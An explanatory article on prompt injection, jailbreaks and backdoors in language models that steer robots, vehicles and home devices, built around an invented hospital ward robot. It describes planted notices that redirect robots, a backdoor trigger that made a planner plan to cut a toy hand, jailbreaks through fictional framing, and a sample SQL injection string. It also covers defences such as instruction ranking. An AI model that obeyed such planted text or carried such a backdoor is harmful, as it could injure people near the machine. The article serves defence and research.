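# Prompt injection and jailbreaks as lasting weaknesses of language models that control physical machines

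## How a language model comes to move a machine

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In both, an attacker puts words, sounds or pictures into a model's input to make its output serve the attacker against the wishes of the model's makers or owners. Engineers now connect these models to robots, vehicles and household devices, where the output can start a motor or open a lock. A part that turns a signal into a physical effect is called an actuator. The way engineers connect the model to the machine determines who can reach an actuator through the model, and by what path.

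### Tokens, prompts and refusals

A language model is a very large mathematical function trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token. A token is a short string of characters, such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. Software cuts the input into tokens and turns each into numbers, which the model uses to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the cycle, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 cycles. Models that accept images or sound turn those into numbers of the same kind, so a photograph of a sign and a typed sentence become part of one sequence.

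The prompt is whatever that sequence contains when the model starts its reply. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. In a robot, the window fills with the day's request, the steps so far, camera pictures and messages from the robot's other software, and the model has no other record of the job. For *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had language models operate a simulated robot arm. As the work went on, they deleted most of the earlier exchange, keeping the first ten turns and the latest few. Most models did about as well as they had with the full exchange. When the team also dropped the first turn, the models lost the basic conventions of the task and began to loop.

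Operators put a system prompt at the start of the context window, before any user input, to set the model's role, list the functions it may call and give it rules. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that may lift up to 10 kg with each arm, must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. They gave leading models of September 2025 rules like this, showed them 164 pictures, and asked them to point at the objects the robot could safely handle. The best model broke the rule in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%. These failures happened without any attack, when the models only had to connect a sentence about weight with a picture of an object. Extra training on such rules helped, and the team's own retrained models beat all the others, but a rule in a system prompt still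 only makes some outputs more probable than others.

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is also learned. In safety training, which follows the basic training on text, the maker trains the model on examples of good conduct and on people's ratings of its replies, until it usually refuses requests that resemble the harmful ones in the examples. The model contains no list of forbidden acts for a program to look up. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* counts this training among several guardrails, along with the system prompt and separate software that screens outputs, and calls them brittle in unusual settings. It cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material on request and gave the pictures to the user, although the same model refuses to give away secrets in text. The institute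 is a new non-profit that seeks donations for work in this field, and one case does not show how often such failures happen. Still, the model learned to refuse mostly from conversations, so there is no particular reason to expect the tendency to carry over to controlling a camera and an arm.

### Three routes from words to motion

The simplest arrangement, letting the model set the motors itself, works badly, partly because the model is too slow. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs roughly 83 commands a second to stay on its feet, while a language model answering without extended reasoning produces 0.2 to 0.4. Even when they paused their simulator between answers to remove this handicap, no model ever got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. With a fixed arm in a simulated kitchen, the models finished between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Engineers therefore put something between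 the model and the motors, in three main ways.

A planner is a language model that breaks a request into steps for other software to carry out. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes one in detail. The company's engineers linked Spot, its four-legged robot with an optional arm, to a Google model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They wrote a few small scripts, or tools, for moving between places, taking pictures, and identifying, grasping and putting down objects, and explained each to the model in plain English. Then they gave the model a to-do list for a living room, which included moving the shoes by the front door to the shoe rack.

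The model first outputs the name of the travel tool and a destination. The script turns this into a command, and Spot's own software calculates where to place each foot. When Spot arrives, the model requests a picture, which enters its context window. The model then picks out a shoe in the picture and calls the grasping tool with that shoe as the target. Spot's software moves the arm and sends back a sentence, for example that the robot has picked up the object, or that it cannot because its hand is full. The model's next output depends on that sentence, and the process repeats until the rack is full.

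Outside content can enter at nearly every link. In the demonstration, the robot's camera picked up instructions handwritten on a whiteboard, and they worked as commands. Every later picture goes into the same context window, along with any text it contains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a newer planner that takes text, images, video and audio and can consult Google Search and Google Calendar, which adds web pages and appointments that strangers may have written. Boston Dynamics stresses that its model cannot invent abilities beyond the tools it has. This limits the kinds of movement available, but not which object the robot grasps or where it puts it, so the tool that sets a shoe on a rack could also set it on a hot stove.

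A vision-language-action model turns visual information and instructions into motor commands (Google DeepMind, 2025), so it doesn't need the list of skills. The Physical AI Safety Institute explains one popular way to build such a model. Developers take a model that already handles images and text and reassign its least-used tokens as "action tokens". They then train it on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, paired with camera images and task descriptions, until it produces the action tokens that reproduce the movements. For a typical arm with a gripper, each command is seven numbers: three to shift the hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. The software sends them to the joints, the camera takes a new picture, and the model computes the next seven. Some other designs use a separate network, attached to the language part, to generate the movement.

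The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports a 2026 demonstration with Apollo 2, a humanoid robot by the American company Apptronik. Told to put the watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to a table, took the can, stepped over to the shelves, bent down and placed it. A single model, Gemini Robotics 2, controlled the whole sequence. Outside content can enter through the spoken instruction and through every camera frame during the movement. There is also no named step between the instruction and the motors, such as "grasp the can", that a checking program could approve or block. Google DeepMind's 2025 version writes out its reasoning before it acts, which a monitor can read, but that text comes from the same model the monitor is meant to check.

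Developers often have a planner direct a vision-language-action model. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind presented in November 2026, in which the planner keeps track of the whole task and the vision-language-action model moves the arms and hands. A sentence that misleads the planner then reaches the second model as an ordinary instruction from the planner.

The remaining route needs no robot, because an assistant on a phone or loudspeaker can use software tools to operate a thermostat, lock or garage door that somebody else may have installed years ago. Suppose a householder says, "Have the bedroom at 21 degrees when I get back." The assistant's system prompt lists the functions it may call. The model first calls the calendar to find out when the owner will be back, and receives the day's entries, including titles and notes that other people wrote in their invitations.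 It then outputs a call with the name of the heating function, the room, the temperature and the time. Ordinary software checks the call's form and passes it to the heating system's controller, and a relay switches on the heat. Because the software checks only the form, it would also accept 30 degrees. Emails, web pages, shared documents, device names and speech from the television can all enter the model's context window along with the owner's request. Of the three routes, this one probably takes in the most text by strangers, because owners want the assistant to read their mail and appointments.

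### Pilots, products and demonstrations

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind's head of robotics, Parada (2026), announced the company's latest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In the most advanced dated test on a working production line, Apollo 2 robots with this model sorted parts for Mercedes-Benz in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). They took metal brackets out of mixed crates and laid them on trays in the order each car required. By Google DeepMind's own count, they succeeded 96% of the time. 宋 notes that the trial is still a proof of concept and that Google has not published its duration, the number of attempts or the speed of the line. Only partner companies have access to the model. It runs on cloud servers, so each command arrives with a delay, according to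 UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

The version before it was much less consistent. For Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists company-reported success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 45.7% for picking things up from the floor and 32% for a task with a dustpan. Google DeepMind claims success rates 30 to 100% higher for the new model, depending on the task.

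General chat models without special robot training lag behind these systems, but they have improved quickly. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) connected Claude Opus 4.7 to a commercial robot dog and let it write the control programs, with a researcher approving its commands. It finished four tasks in under ten minutes. A team of Anthropic employees had needed 181 minutes with help from an older Claude, and a second team without that help had needed 361. Claude's programs failed to bring back a beach ball, as the human teams' programs had. In the tests by Berman and colleagues a month later, no model could walk a real robot dog once around the office corridors. One model saw its target reflected in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until somebody stopped it. Stronger language models have been released since.

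Products that customers already use give the language model a narrower job. Boston Dynamics calls its tidying robot an experiment, but its customers can already get an inspection tool for Spot that runs on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Google DeepMind (2026) added gauge reading to that model after working with Boston Dynamics. The tool interprets images rather than moving an arm, though a wrong reading can mislead an engineer.

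The same split appears in hospitals. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses robots to deliver specimens, medications and equipment, a job that robots did before language models existed. 韩 (2026), in *机器人进药房、大模型进系统！健麾信息加速布局“AI+医疗*, describes a humanoid in a Shanghai hospital pharmacy that recognises medicine boxes, picks them up and carries them to the dispensing machine. The report relies largely on the account of the robot's maker, which has also connected a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to its dispensing and maintenance software but presents that as a separate line of work. Taipei Veterans General Hospital signed a letter of intent with the manufacturer Foxconn in October 2025 and about a year later demonstrated robots that carry chemotherapy drugs and verify identities at the handover. Foxconn names AI agents as something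 to explore next, according to 聯合新聞網's *鴻海攜手臺北榮總打造智慧醫療新場域 AI 化療自動化系統正式亮相*.

### A ward robot and the two professions that would check it

The hospital ward robot used as an example from here on is invented. It has a wheeled base and one arm, weighs 80 kg and drives at up to 1.2 metres per second, a normal walking pace. It reads labels with its cameras, takes spoken requests from patients and staff, and delivers meals and medicines. A language model acts as its planner and calls a few prepared skills: drive to a place, read a label, pick up, put down, hand over.

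If that planner were as slow as the models Berman and colleagues timed, it would produce an output every 2.5 to 5 seconds, and at top speed the robot would travel 3 to 6 metres between outputs. Protecting a patient who steps out of a doorway requires something faster, such as a laser scanner that cuts the drive power when anything comes too close. Designing such protection is part of functional safety, the engineering discipline that makes sure a control system's failures do not injure people. Its practitioners list the ways the machine could hurt someone, judge how bad each would be, and estimate how often the protective mechanism itself will fail. IEC 61508, the field's general standard, expresses that estimate as a probability of dangerous failure per hour for mechanisms in constant use. Relays wear out and cables break without anyone intending it, so past failures are a fair guide to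 future ones. Industrial robots have more specific standards, including ISO 10218-1, and ISO/TS 15066 for robots that share a space with people. Jindal and colleagues drew on both for their test.

A security engineer looking at the same robot wants to know who might wish to misuse it, what that person can reach and how hard the attempt would be. A visitor can stick a note on a meal tray, and a patient in the next bed can talk to the robot all afternoon. How often an input occurs in normal operation is of very little help here, because an attacker who has found one that would occur by accident once in ten million deliveries can use it whenever he likes. Security teams also want to change software as soon as someone discovers a hole, whereas functional safety engineers want to leave it alone after they have tested and certified it, because every change means checking again that it still works.

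Research on robots with AI in them has inherited the division. In their survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) find that one group of researchers focuses on the model's vulnerability to prompt injection and jailbreaks, while another focuses on sensors and motors that may fail. They argue that both groups miss failures that arise where the two meet, because a plan can make sense in words and still be physically dangerous, and the same action can be harmless in one position and harmful in another. They base this argument on sorting published attacks and failures into types, and do not measure how common each type is. On the ward, for example, "Put the cup down" is the same skill call whether the cup holds cold water or fresh tea, and whether it lands on the bedside table or on the blanket over a patient's legs.

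## What prompt injection and jailbreaking are, and how they differ

A patient, a visitor and an office clerk could each use words to make the ward robot deliver the wrong medicine, and the hospital would need a different defence against each. Three questions help tell their attacks apart: who supplies the input, whose intention the attack defeats and who suffers the harm.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider gets the model to follow an instruction against the wishes of the person it serves. The outsider may address the model directly, as when a stranger talks to a robot in a corridor. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a sign. In a jailbreak, the model's own user words a request so that the model does what its maker trained or told it to refuse.

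| Attack | Who supplies the input | Whose intention it defeats | Who usually suffers when the model only produces text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | An outsider who addresses the model | The user's or operator's | The user or operator |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who plants content where the model will read it | The user's | The user, often without noticing |
| Jailbreak | The user | The maker's or operator's | The maker's reputation, or people whom the user harms later |

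When the model controls a machine, the last column no longer distinguishes the attacks, because a moving arm can hit anyone within its reach. The injured person may be neither the user nor the owner, and may never have spoken to the robot.

### Where the terms come from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published results from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. He had asked it to translate a text into French, but the text contained a request to output a taunt instead. The model output the taunt, even after he added a warning to his prompt that the text might contain tricks. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took it from SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste whatever a visitor types into a database command, which lets the visitor add commands of their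 own. Programmers building products on GPT-3 were similarly pasting customers' text after their own instructions.

A recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any message that mentioned remote work, soon became an example. Strangers quickly got it to post a threat against the US president. This was direct prompt injection, because they addressed the bot openly and had no right to decide what it posted. Like Willison, the company Preamble described the weakness that year, calling it a critical vulnerability in GPT-3. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, links to both of their posts.

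"Jailbreaking" came from ChatGPT's users. According to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), many of them reported shortly after its release that they could get round its restrictions by describing a fictional scene in which the chatbot had none, or by having it simulate a "developer mode". The paper is mainly about indirect prompt injection, an attack the team introduced and named. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model reads web pages and emails, someone with no access to it can steer it remotely. They tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. Text on the page that was invisible to people still changed the model's output.

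They also listed the ways planted text can reach a model. An attacker can put it on a page that a search is likely to bring up, or email it to an assistant that sorts the mail. He can trick the user into copying it from a website and pasting it into the chat. He can also hide it in an image, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a sentence in his CV so that the recruiter's model approves him for interview.

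Many people kept using "prompt injection" for both kinds of attack, and Willison (2024) objected that the two are not the same. By his definitions, as reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection is an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted input, while jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model itself. He argues that an attack is not prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are combined.

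In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) insists on the distinction for a practical reason. He explains that developers who think prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into giving a napalm recipe see it as an embarrassment for the chatbot's maker and ignore it, even though their own product may read strangers' emails and act on them.

Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP, a foundation that ranks software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The company, which sells security products, grants that this makes sense, since both attacks work through crafted input, but warns that it hides differences that matter when choosing a defence. *Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024) instead treats injection as a technique and jailbreaking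 as one of the goals an attacker may use it for. A note on a wall that gets a robot to do something its maker prohibited is an injection, because the instruction comes from the robot's surroundings, and it also has the effect of a jailbreak.

Willison's test needs adjusting for a robot. The ward robot's context window always joins trusted and untrusted text. By his wording, a patient who gets the robot to break a rule in its system prompt commits prompt injection, while one who gets it to act against its safety training commits a jailbreak. A patient may do both in one sentence without knowing where either rule came from. People protecting the ward would find it simpler to ask whether the speaker was entitled to use the robot at all.

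### One injury and three attackers

Suppose that the patient in bed 12 is allergic to penicillin, and that the robot gives her the penicillin meant for bed 14.

The man in bed 14 might have caused this with a jailbreak. If he didn't want his tablets, he could have spent the afternoon drawing the robot into an invented game until it put them on his neighbour's table, even though the hospital had told it to give medicine only to the named patient. The hospital can't stop the robot from listening to him, because patients are supposed to talk to it. But the hospital can limit which requests the robot accepts from patients, so that he can ask for water or a nurse but only logged-in staff can change where a medicine goes.

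A visitor could get the same result by taping up a notice that beds 12 and 14 have changed places. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives a very similar example, in which a hospital delivery robot's camera reads a notice that a nurse station has closed and that packages should go to another one. The new route involves no collision or speeding, so a system that checks only for physical danger would allow it.

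The proposed remedy is to label every piece of information with how it entered the system. Text from the camera may count as an observation, but the software accepts a change of destination only from an authenticated operator or supervisor. In a small preliminary test, two language models accepted planted changes in 109 of 240 trials, and the fixed rules blocked all 109 resulting actions.

Screening the notice for suspicious wording would be a much weaker defense, because injections can work without it. *SoK* (2026), a classification of injection techniques, includes instructions that address a human reader and never mention AI, but the model follows them anyway. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes planted signs that only label one basket as the usual place for things, without giving a command.

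Or the clerk could open the delivery list and change "14" to "12". This is forgery, and it has little to do with language models, because the planner reads the false list correctly and a delivery robot from before language models would have gone to the same bed. A digital signature protects against it. The pharmacist's software computes a code from the list with a secret key, and any later change to the list makes the code invalid.

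If the clerk instead uses the list's remarks field to type a sentence about swapping the beds, and the planner acts on it, that is indirect prompt injection. The signature does not protect against this if the pharmacist signed the list after the sentence was added. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that a signature does not show that a mission is safe or correctly written.

In this example, a scanner that releases the box only when its barcode matches the patient's wristband would stop all three attackers, but it would not prevent harm from a cup of hot tea.

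### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take the shortest way to bed 12, and a cleaner has put a wet-floor sign in the corridor. The cleaner has no authority over the robot, but her sign is not a prompt injection, because the people the robot serves would still want it to go around the puddle. The same sign would be an injection if a thief put it up to send the robot down an empty corridor, even though the robot's camera would record the same image.

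In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem "trust boundary confusion". They imagine a car that meets a sign reading "turn right". The sign may direct the car round a roadblock, it may be for an unrelated car park, or an attacker may have put it there to send the car off a cliff. The car therefore can't safely ignore all signs or follow all of them. The six existing defences that the team tested ignored useful signs far too often.

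One partial answer is to let signs make a robot only more cautious. A sign could make it slow down, stop or take a detour, but never give it a new destination or make it pick up a different object. Anyone could then stop the robot with a piece of paper, which can also do harm if, for example, it delays medicine on a hospital ward. Chepuri and Srivastava cite work on this attack, in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot standing still.

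A road worker who waves a driverless car into the oncoming lane is a harder case. The passenger did not ask for this, and the car should normally never do it. But the signal is not untrusted content, which is content from a party with no right to give the model orders, because the road worker has the right to direct traffic. The same gesture from a man in a borrowed yellow vest who lacks that right would be untrusted content.

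Chang and colleagues try to define the difference by results. A sign is helpful if acting on it yields a plan that meets the safety rules, and misleading if the plan departs from the user's request or breaks those rules. A sign that prompts a safe detour the passenger didn't ask for fits both definitions, whether a road worker or a thief is holding it. Outside these definitions, they add that the misleading sign makes the car deviate "without good reason", but whether the reason is good depends on who is holding the sign, and the car can't tell that from the picture. It would need confirmation from another source, perhaps the highway authority's list of roadworks or a person watching the camera feed.

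Prompt injection comes from an outsider, so an owner who orders a robot to cause harm is not using it. He is jailbreaking the robot only if he gets past a refusal, and some robot models don't refuse. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model called π0.5 by adding reasons to its instructions, some hinting at harm and others stating it outright. The model completed 97.1% of the control runs and 95.4% of the runs where the harm was stated outright.

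A second model, called OFT, finished none of the 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason. It failed even when the reason was harmless, because its training had never included an instruction with a reason attached, so these failures are not evidence that it refused harmful requests. An owner who gets a robot to hurt someone by asking it to is using a machine that lacks a safeguard, not attacking the model. Requiring signed orders would not stop him, because he holds the signing key.

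The reverse problem is a harmful request phrased in innocent words. The same paper tested guard models, separate programs that screen requests before they reach the robot. The guards flagged 92 to 98% of the instructions that stated the harm outright. When the wording only implied the harm, most guards flagged between 0 and 2%, and the best, Llama Guard 3, flagged 6% at one level of explicitness and 33% at the next. Making the guards stricter made them reject harmless instructions too.

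People can disagree about such requests even when they can see the whole exchange. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5 because, as Anthropic understood it, officials had learned of a jailbreak. Posts collected by Willison include an account from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report. She said the model refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. They then turned its output into test scripts, partly by hand.

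Anthropic called this a potential narrow jailbreak, while Moussouris called it the model working as intended, since repairing code means finding its faults. Both requests lead to much the same knowledge, and one is an attack because of the requester's purpose. The same problem arises when a robot is told "bring me the scissors from the trolley", because a nurse and a malicious visitor would use the same words.

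### Backdoors, altered images and plain errors

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone trains into a model and that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Ma and colleagues distinguish backdoors from jailbreaks by timing. An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the model during training, but jailbreaks a finished model by manipulating its input.

In *MuTRAP*, presented at a robotics conference in 2026, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor for robot planners. Robot companies often use a general language model on somebody else's server and adapt it to their own tasks by training a small add-on called a soft prompt. In the experiment, the soft prompt was a set of 64 learned inputs that the software puts in front of every request. The team left the large model unchanged and trained the soft prompt on household tasks with matching plans,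 after adding trigger words to about a tenth of the data and pairing those examples with a harmful plan.

They repeated this with seven models, all small by current standards. When a trigger was present, the planners produced the complete harmful plan in 97.3 to 100% of cases. Without one, at least 99.4% of their plans were normal, so an owner who tested the robot in the usual way would probably not notice anything wrong.

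With ten hand-picked triggers, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which would soon expose the backdoor. With ten triggers selected by the team's own method, the figure was 2.5%.

In a demonstration, the team connected such a planner to a robot arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. They asked it to serve an apple and added the trigger, an invented word. The planner's steps were to find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab it and cut the hand, and the arm carried them out. Popular Science describes the same scene with a different, two-letter trigger.

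Rakin, one of the researchers, thinks the attack is practical because many robotics companies use models trained by third parties, according to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*. Defence therefore starts with checking who trained each part of the system. A filter for persuasive or threatening language is unlikely to catch a nonsense word. An attacker would still have to get the trigger into the robot's input, and in the experiment it was part of the task description. A note on a meal tray might also work, but MuTRAP did not test this.

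An altered image can mislead a robot without giving it any order. Someone might stick a printed pattern on a medicine box so that the vision system takes it for a different medicine. The planner then chooses the correct action but applies it to the wrong box. The remedy is better perception or a second sensor, such as a barcode reader. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attack drones and vehicles with misleading signs that people can also read. They class this as indirect prompt injection because it exploits the model's understanding of language, and they argue that the usual defenses against altered images are not enough.

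Some attacks fall between the two. Chang and colleagues also tested image noise that people can't see, which an algorithm adjusts until the model outputs the plan the attacker wants. The attacker chooses the robot's action, as in an injection, but a program that searches the image for text will find nothing.

Plain errors involve no attacker. Greshake and colleagues note that Bing Chat produced unsettling, hostile replies soon after its launch without anyone trying to provoke them. The notice in Chepuri and Srivastava's hospital may be out of date because the nurse station reopened and nobody took the paper down. The robot then makes the same trip as it would if a malicious visitor had put up the notice, and its logs may look exactly the same.

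## Why the weakness is not treated as an ordinary bug

A repair to an ordinary software flaw usually holds against later attacks of the same kind. In December 2025 David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that prompt injection probably won't have such a lasting repair. He compares it with older injection flaws, which software makers fixed by enforcing a boundary between instructions and data. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, because it only computes the next token from the text so far. Developers can therefore only make attacks rarer and less harmful.

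He says only that there is "a good chance" of this. His argument covers what kind of repair is possible, but not how rare successful attacks might become.

### A database query beside a prompt

Suppose the hospital keeps its deliveries in a database, and staff look them up on a web page by typing a surname. A careless programmer builds the database command by pasting whatever they type between two quotation marks:

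`SELECT medicine FROM deliveries WHERE surname = 'Novak'`

A visitor with access to the page can type `Novak' OR 'a'='a` instead of a surname. The quotation mark after the name ends the surname early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the visitor gets a list of the whole ward's medicines.

The standard repair is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a placeholder, `surname = ?`, and the database prepares to search the surname column and return the matching rows. The program then sends the typed text separately, as a value. The database compares it with the surnames and finds no patient called "Novak' OR 'a'='a". The programmer doesn't have to anticipate specific tricks, because no value can reach the part of the database that interprets the command.

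The ward robot's software also combines text from several sources. It starts with the system prompt, which includes the rule that medicine goes only to the named patient. It then adds a nurse's request to take a box to bed 14, followed by the text in the camera picture, including a visitor's notice that beds 12 and 14 have changed places. Special markers show where each part begins and what kind of source it came from. The software turns the text and markers into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its output from the whole sequence.

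The database's command was fixed before the visitor's text arrived, but the planner's command doesn't exist until the model generates it from input that already includes the notice. Developers can't send the notice later through a separate channel, because the model has only one. They could leave out camera text, but then the robot couldn't read the label on the box. The maker trained the model on sequences that contain the markers, so the markers affect its output, but only by changing probabilities.

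The fix for SQL injection spread slowly. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old, and according to David C it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), which offers a proof that today's designs cannot prevent injection completely, compares prompt injection to buffer overflows instead, in which an input that is too long spills into memory that controls the program. Programmers needed decades of partial protections and eventually new programming languages to contain those. A boundary between instructions and data can therefore come late, through redesign, and its absence from today's models doesn't show that nobody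 will ever build one.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than a kind of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person making a request and wrongly uses them on that person's behalf. Suppose a hospital's print service is allowed to read every file on the server. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does. The usual repair is to make the service check the clerk's rights before it opens a file. This works because every request comes with the name of whoever made it.

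The ward robot is also a deputy, since it can take a medicine box to any bed and a visitor can't. But when its planner outputs a call to hand over a box, the call doesn't identify who requested it. The planner computed the call from the system prompt, the nurse's request and the notice together, and the call doesn't show which of them determined it. The labelling scheme of Chepuri and Srivastava adds the requester's identity, but in software outside the model.

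David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", and argues that they can't be repaired the way a classical confused deputy can. Developers should assume that a successful attacker can do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow, which for the ward robot means driving, picking things up and handing them over. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

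### Training a model to rank its sources

A model's design does not separate instructions from data, but training can give the model a tendency to treat them differently. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine. They proposed ranking the developer's system prompt first, the user's messages second, and web pages and other tool results last.

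A model that ignored all lower-ranked text would be safe from injection but not very useful. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, should answer in Spanish when a customer asks it to. The team therefore trained the model for two cases. When instructions were compatible, they split up a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, they mostly trained the model to answer as if the lower one weren't there.

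After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was much better at keeping its system prompt secret and resisted kinds of attack that the training had left out, but it also refused harmless requests more often. As a simplification, the team taught the model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool results, so a robot trained the same way might ignore a wet-floor sign.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the newer version of this work, also from OpenAI, defines the ranking exactly. It starts with the set of all possible responses. The system prompt narrows this set to the responses that obey it, and each lower rank narrows the set further. The model should ignore any instruction that would leave the set empty. Formally, if C_i is the set of responses that satisfy rank i, the permitted set B_i is B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, or B_{i−1} if that intersection is empty.

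Taken literally, this rule allows any planted instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. If the nurse has told the robot where to take a box but not when, a notice telling robots to wait twenty minutes by the lift doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction, so a model that followed the ranking perfectly would wait.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote conflicting messages and kept revising them against the current version of GPT-5-Mini. Averaged over 16 tests, the share of responses that respected the ranking of instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's fixed set of planted instructions, the share rose from 44% to 100%.

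People who could keep trying succeeded more often than the fixed set of attacks. The team hired 127 remote workers to break the model on the training tasks, offering them a shared bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though their average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. The rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked each response. When OpenAI trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

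One explanation for the gap is that a model can resist planted text for two reasons. It may represent the text as coming from a web page and so give it no authority, or the text may resemble attacks from its training. A fixed test can't distinguish these reasons, but only the first would protect against a new kind of attack. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal representations of models to find out which reason applied, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

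Researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different sources, then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the internal numbers of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in which the model had written out its reasoning. The classifier gave the reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's, so the style of the text had outweighed the marker.

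In 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a related attack, rewriting the planted text to keep its argument but remove its imitated style cut success from 61% to 10%, so the style itself seems to help cause the attack's success. *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the team's prediction of endless patching unless models acquire "genuine role perception".

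Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily make a model harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports tests in which models retrained on the larger of two collections of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four cases, apparently because the larger collection held many rewordings of a few tricks. Ranking text by how much the model should trust it also depends on ordinary software attaching the right markers. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust a marker will also trust text that has received it by mistake.

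### Marking data inside the model

A developer can change the model so that it represents data differently from instructions from the start, instead of relying on markers in the text. The best-documented attempt is *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025). A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the word "open" gets the same embedding whether the owner or a web page supplied it. ASIDE changes the embedding when the word arrives as data, by dividing the list into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This doesn't make the model larger, and the sender of an email can't undo it because the email program, not the text, determines what counts as data.

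The team modified six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples that included no attacks. For comparison, they gave the standard models the same training, with markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. On four sets of planted instructions, the average attack success rate was lower with the modified models, falling from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. Results varied a lot between models. On the last set, Qwen3 8B went from 45.3% to 7.6%, while Llama 2 7B got slightly worse.

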